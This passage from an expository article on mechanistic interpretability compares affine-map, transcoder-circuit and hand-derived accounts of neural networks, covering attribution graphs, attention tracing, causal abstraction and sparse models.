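Affine maps can also score well on this measure. If a set of inputs is known to lie in one region, a single map gives an exact guarantee for all of them, which is about as compact as a proof can be. Chu and colleagues' network for coats and pullovers comes close to this, with nearly all its training images in one region. The modular addition network can't be covered by so few maps unless many of its input pairs share regions, and the feature account gives the best reason to expect that any do.

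Other measures may turn out to be better. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses Gross and colleagues' proofs and proposes "heuristic explanations" as a way around the problems of formal verification. It scores these explanations by a different method, surprise accounting, and comes with a draft explanation of the same model, which finds the largest number.

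## Whether feature and circuit accounts meet the same standard

The integral account of modular addition describes a very small network. Nobody can work out by hand the role of every unit in a language model with billions of weights, so researchers train tools that find features and trace the connections between them. The objections to the affine map apply to these tools too. Matching the network's output exactly does not establish the mechanism, and an account that holds a gate fixed does not explain why the gate is on.

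### How a transcoder replaces a layer

Between its attention layers, a transformer has multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small feedforward networks that usually have one hidden layer and process each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total for the token, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Many MLP neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a diagram of connected neurons can be hard to interpret.

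Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace the MLP with a transcoder. This also has one hidden layer of ReLU units, but many more of them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input, and each entry of z is the activation of one feature. A feature's row of W_enc, its encoder vector, determines how strongly it responds. Its column of W_dec, its decoder vector, is what it adds to the output. Training minimises the squared difference between TC(x) and the MLP's output, plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any one input. In a blind test on a model with 410 million weights, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random features interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 1 uninterpretable.

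Consider an early feature i and a later feature j at the same token. The early feature adds its activation z_i times its decoder vector d_i to the residual stream. The later feature takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector e_j. Leaving normalisation aside, the direct contribution of i to the preactivation of j is

z_i × (d_i · e_j).

Only the activation z_i depends on the input, because the dot product comes from the trained weights. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 4 contributes 2 and an activation of 1 contributes 0.5.

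The same calculation can show what a feature responds to without running the model. For one feature of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of its encoder vector with the embedding of each token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all parts of European surnames, most of them Polish.

A gradient through the original MLP has no such fixed part. With ReLUs, the gradient is the matrix of one region's affine map, so it holds for only one gate pattern. Network A, for example, returns the larger of two positive inputs. Its coefficient of x2 changes from 0 at (5, 3) to 1 at (5, 6), while the weight from x2 to the hidden unit h2 is −1 at both points.

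An MLP's weights are as fixed as a transcoder's, and both contain nonlinear units. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that the nonlinearity is an obstacle in the MLP but acceptable in the transcoder because sparsity makes the transcoder's units interpretable. A fixed weight then connects two things that a person can name. If an early feature activates a later one in one text, it will probably do so in others, unless features with negative weights counteract it. The transcoder's advantage therefore depends on how interpretable its features are.

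Weights that are the same for every input can also mislead, because they don't show on their own which connections matter. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found that features which are never active together can have large weights between them, because millions of features share the same residual stream. Many of the strongest connections to a feature that promotes the names of games had nothing obvious to do with games. Accounting for how often two features are active together gave a more sensible list, but the ranking then depended heavily on those statistics.

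### What an attribution graph freezes

Ameisen and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic, build a replacement model by substituting cross-layer transcoders for every MLP in a language model. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. For an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions didn't inflate the figure.

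Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report 98.7% for a replacement model of Qwen-3 0.6B. Their model holds attention patterns and normalisation fixed, while Ameisen and colleagues let both vary in the 50% test, so the two figures aren't comparable.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at the values the original model computes, much as Golden does for the detached Jacobian. They also add whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce in each layer. The local model matches the original's output exactly on that prompt.

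An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens and the corrections, which appear as "error nodes". The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the total weight of the direct paths between them, including paths through the frozen attention. Apart from constants, the edges into a feature add up to its preactivation.

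This exactness is as easy to obtain as exactness at a point. Each correction is the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's, so even a transcoder with random features would match perfectly once corrected. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the match does not guarantee the same mechanism. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges from it further away.

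An attribution graph is also a local affine map, but its edges have not been multiplied out. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which applies the method to the text-to-image model FLUX.1, points out that the local model is an affine function of the input embeddings and the feature activations if the set of active features is held fixed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to Gemma 3 4B, similarly freezes the ReLUs along with everything else and calls the result "locally linear around that input". Multiplying out all the edges would give one matrix from tokens to outputs, with the same faults as A.

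A feature circuit still has advantages over the unmultiplied chain W3 D2 W2 D1 W1. Researchers have studied what its features respond to in many other texts, so they can name its intermediate steps. The circuit also shows why a feature is on. If a feature's preactivation is the sum of 3 from one earlier feature and −1 from another, the feature is on because of the first and would turn off without it. Chu and colleagues' boundary features give the same kind of explanation in terms of pixels.

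Addition shows what this makes possible. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, completes "36+59=", some features estimate the rough size of the sum while others work out its last digit. One feature responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such intermediate features. Suppose a feature read the two numbers directly and was on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Each number makes its own contribution to the preactivation p, so

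p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4).

If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be on for a sum of 4 or 6, so no single feature can detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. This argument is about the limits of what a gate can do over many inputs, which a map with fixed gates cannot show.

Feature names can be wrong. Based on examples in ordinary text, Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature represented a sum ending in 5, but it was actually for numbers ending in 6 and 9. They discovered the mistake because they could check addition features on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. No complete list of inputs exists for checking a feature that seems to detect harmful requests.

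Error nodes leave a further gap, because they have no incoming edges and no interpretation. Two scores measure how much of a graph bypasses them. The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that passes through features. The completeness score gives partial credit when only some of the inputs to an important node are accounted for. On one example prompt, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that, averaged over 100 prompts, its training method scored higher on both measures than three other designs.

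When Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled capital letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. Even a successful graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning, so researchers have to group similar features by hand to make it readable.

### Why the model attended where it did

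Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output. The graph shows that the model repeated a name from the prompt, but not why it attended to that name.

The gating objection also applies to attention. An attention weight determines how much information passes from one token to another, as a gate determines whether a unit's value passes on, and the graph copies these weights from the original model's run. Ameisen and colleagues admit that this makes their graphs "essentially useless" when the computation depends mainly on attention. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the graph showed that the model answered B because it had attended to option B, but not why it had attended to that option.

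Researchers still use frozen attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that freezing attention makes the direct effects between features exact but omits the features' influence on attention patterns. Mao and colleagues also freeze attention when they study how Qwen-3 models store and recall facts for an AI agent. In the smallest model, switching off the features they had identified for extracting and recalling facts had no detectable effect. They specify that this result concerns only the path through the MLPs, so some of the extraction and recall could still happen in the attention layers.

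Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, trace attention back to features. An attention head compares the current token's residual stream, x_q, with that of a token it could attend to, x_k. Its score is x_qᵀ W x_k, where W comes from the head's fixed weights. If each stream is a sum of features, with activations a_i at the current token and b_j at the other token, multiplying out gives

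score = Σ a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W v_j) + terms for biases and errors,

where the sum covers all pairs of features and v_i and v_j are their directions. As with transcoders, each term is a product of activations, which depend on the input, and a weight, which does not. Ge and colleagues had used the same expansion on GPT-2 small. In a sentence that repeated the word "WebM", they found that a "Web" feature on the current token attended to a feature meaning that the previous token was "Web".

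In the Aunt Sally example, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the earlier "Sally", but only as an input to those heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

By tracing attention, Kamath and colleagues also found a mechanism by which Haiku answers "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour in the question suits it, and another set does so when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed which set attended and turned the answer from "yes" to "no". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to recall a banana's colour first and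 then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

This answers much of the gating objection, but a token's score alone does not determine how much attention it gets. A softmax turns the scores for all the tokens into weights that add up to 1. A token with a score of 3 gets 73% of the attention if the only other token scores 2, but 11% if a third token scores 5. An explanation of the 11% must also explain the other tokens' scores. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores but have no automatic way of finding the ones that matter.

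Their method of explaining attention also brings back the problem that transcoders were meant to solve. To identify which heads carry each connection, they replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so the connections through the MLPs are gradients again. They accept that these connections may be highly local to the prompt.

Other researchers have looked for simpler ways to describe attention. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional features that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) takes the space in which a head compares tokens, splits it into interpretable parts, and measures how much of each attention score the parts leave unexplained. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates a score for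 every pair of features from the weights alone, so the scores don't depend on a particular prompt, but it acknowledges that they can't show which feature draws the most attention.

### The same output by another route

A substitute can reproduce a layer's output without sharing its mechanism. Network D, which starts from x1 and adds any amount by which x2 exceeds it, gives the same output as network A on all positive inputs. If x1 were usually the larger input, a limit on the number of active units would favour network D, because at (5, 3) it has one active unit and network A has two. But if network A's difference unit were switched off, a circuit diagram of network D would give the wrong output for network A.

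The only way to catch such a mistake is to change something inside the original model. Ameisen and colleagues did this by suppressing features and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature, good evidence that the graphs capture something real. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

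The addition example shows that a circuit's predictions can match the results of interventions only roughly. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6 in "36+59=", the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. They also usually changed several features at once, chose the layers where the effect was largest and kept attention fixed. These tests support the broad outline of a circuit better than its details.

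Mazur and colleagues ran a stricter test on image models, using judges who did not know which images had been altered. The researchers tried to overcome the model's tendency to give objects their usual colours. Changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing only the feature for the desired colour. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features that merely tended to be active at the same time.

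*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses the local linear map to test transcoders, comparing a transcoder's Jacobian at a given token with the Jacobian of the MLP it replaces. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, their cosine similarity was only about 0.3. Nearly all of this agreement came from features that closely matched a single MLP neuron. The remaining features alone reached about 0.05.

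The exact local map is useful for checking a substitute, because two functions with different Jacobians at a point respond differently to small changes there. Low Jacobian similarity is therefore evidence that the transcoder does not compute the same function near that input, even if its output is close. Matching Jacobians would not prove that the mechanisms match, since networks A and D have the same local maps but different mechanisms.

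Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that researchers may need transcoders less than they thought. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear correction for the output. The resulting models' text predictions were closer to the original model's than those of models with transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoders better than neurons, but they did not use this correction. Transcoders were better at detecting specific two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases tested, the chosen transcoder feature was active on the phrase in the text that activated it most. For neurons, the figure was close to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model really represents such features. They also tested how transcoders respond to small changes, but not how they respond to interventions.

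### Several circuits for one behaviour

Another objection is that several circuits can account equally well for the same behaviour. If either of two wheel detectors is enough to make a network answer "car", the network contains two circuits that each reproduce that answer. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation for small networks that compute logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations.

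The features can also vary between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer from different random starting weights. About 30% of features had a close match in the other transcoder when each had about 32,000 features, but only about 2% did when each had a million. Two researchers using the same method and data could therefore draw different graphs of the same computation.

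The affine map is unique in its region, but only because all mechanisms that produce the same outputs there have the same map. Circuit accounts make claims about the hidden layers, which leaves more room for disagreement and error. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network.

Different methods sometimes agree. Earlier researchers traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski then searched three transcoders and found features that closely copy these neurons. Removing the contributions of these features reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, while removing those of less closely aligned features had no comparable effect. A circuit that appears in both the neurons and the trained features is more credible than one found with only one method.

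Causal abstraction tests whether the variables of a simpler model correspond to parts of a network, and it has a more serious version of the problem. The researcher has to choose a function that translates the network's activations into those variables. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that if this function can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm. They even obtained perfect matching scores for language models with random weights, which can't do the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to".

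The translation between a network's activations and an explanation's variables can itself perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, but they then have to assume that the network represents the relevant variables linearly. Running the same search for a translation on an untrained network is a useful check, similar to the randomisation tests for saliency maps. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is not evidence of a mechanism.

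### Circuits without a substitute

One response to these problems is to train a model whose own units are easier to interpret. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which most of the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a string in code with the right quotation mark, they removed every part that the task didn't need. The remaining circuits included the attention steps and were small enough to examine connection by connection.

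These circuits consist of the model's own parts, so the explanation doesn't rely on a substitute that could work differently from the model. They can still have more than one interpretation, and researchers still have to find out what their units detect. The main drawback is that sparse models take a lot of compute to train and are less capable than ordinary models of the same size. The OpenAI researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, but the sparse model is then a substitute for the dense one.

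*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes a smaller change, training an existing model further to make its attention sparse. Accounting for 90% of the influence along an average edge of an attribution graph took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer attention heads in the sparse model than in the ordinary GPT-2. The sparsity leaves far fewer cases to explain, though it doesn't explain why a head attends to a token.

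### The three kinds of account compared

Algorithms that researchers derive by hand, such as the integral for modular addition, avoid some of the difficulties with trained substitutes. Their features have mathematical definitions, and researchers can often check them on every possible input. These algorithms are not exact either, and the integral account does not fit every network that Yip and colleagues trained. So far, this approach has worked best on small networks and narrow tasks.

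The objection to the affine map was that it leaves out the hidden steps. Circuit accounts describe those steps, so experiments can show where the accounts are wrong. Requiring a mechanistic explanation to be exact, complete and unique would be a different standard, and neither transcoder circuits nor hand-derived algorithms would meet it.

| | Affine map of one region | Transcoder circuits | Hand-derived algorithms |
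|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Exact throughout the region | Exact on one prompt with error terms; without them, about 50% agreement in Ameisen and colleagues' test | Approximate, with errors that researchers can measure |
| Scope | One region, which may contain a single input of interest | One prompt for a graph; all prompts for the fixed weights, which are harder to interpret | All inputs to a narrow task |
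| Intermediate features | None | Learned features, whose names may be wrong and which vary between training runs | Features with mathematical definitions |
| Gates | Taken as given | Earlier features explain why a feature is on; attention needs separate tracing | An approximate rule predicts them in the modular addition network |
| Support from interventions | Cannot predict the effect of changing a hidden unit | Good for broad outlines, weaker for details and distant layers | Replacing the ReLU in a similar network had the effects that the integral predicts |
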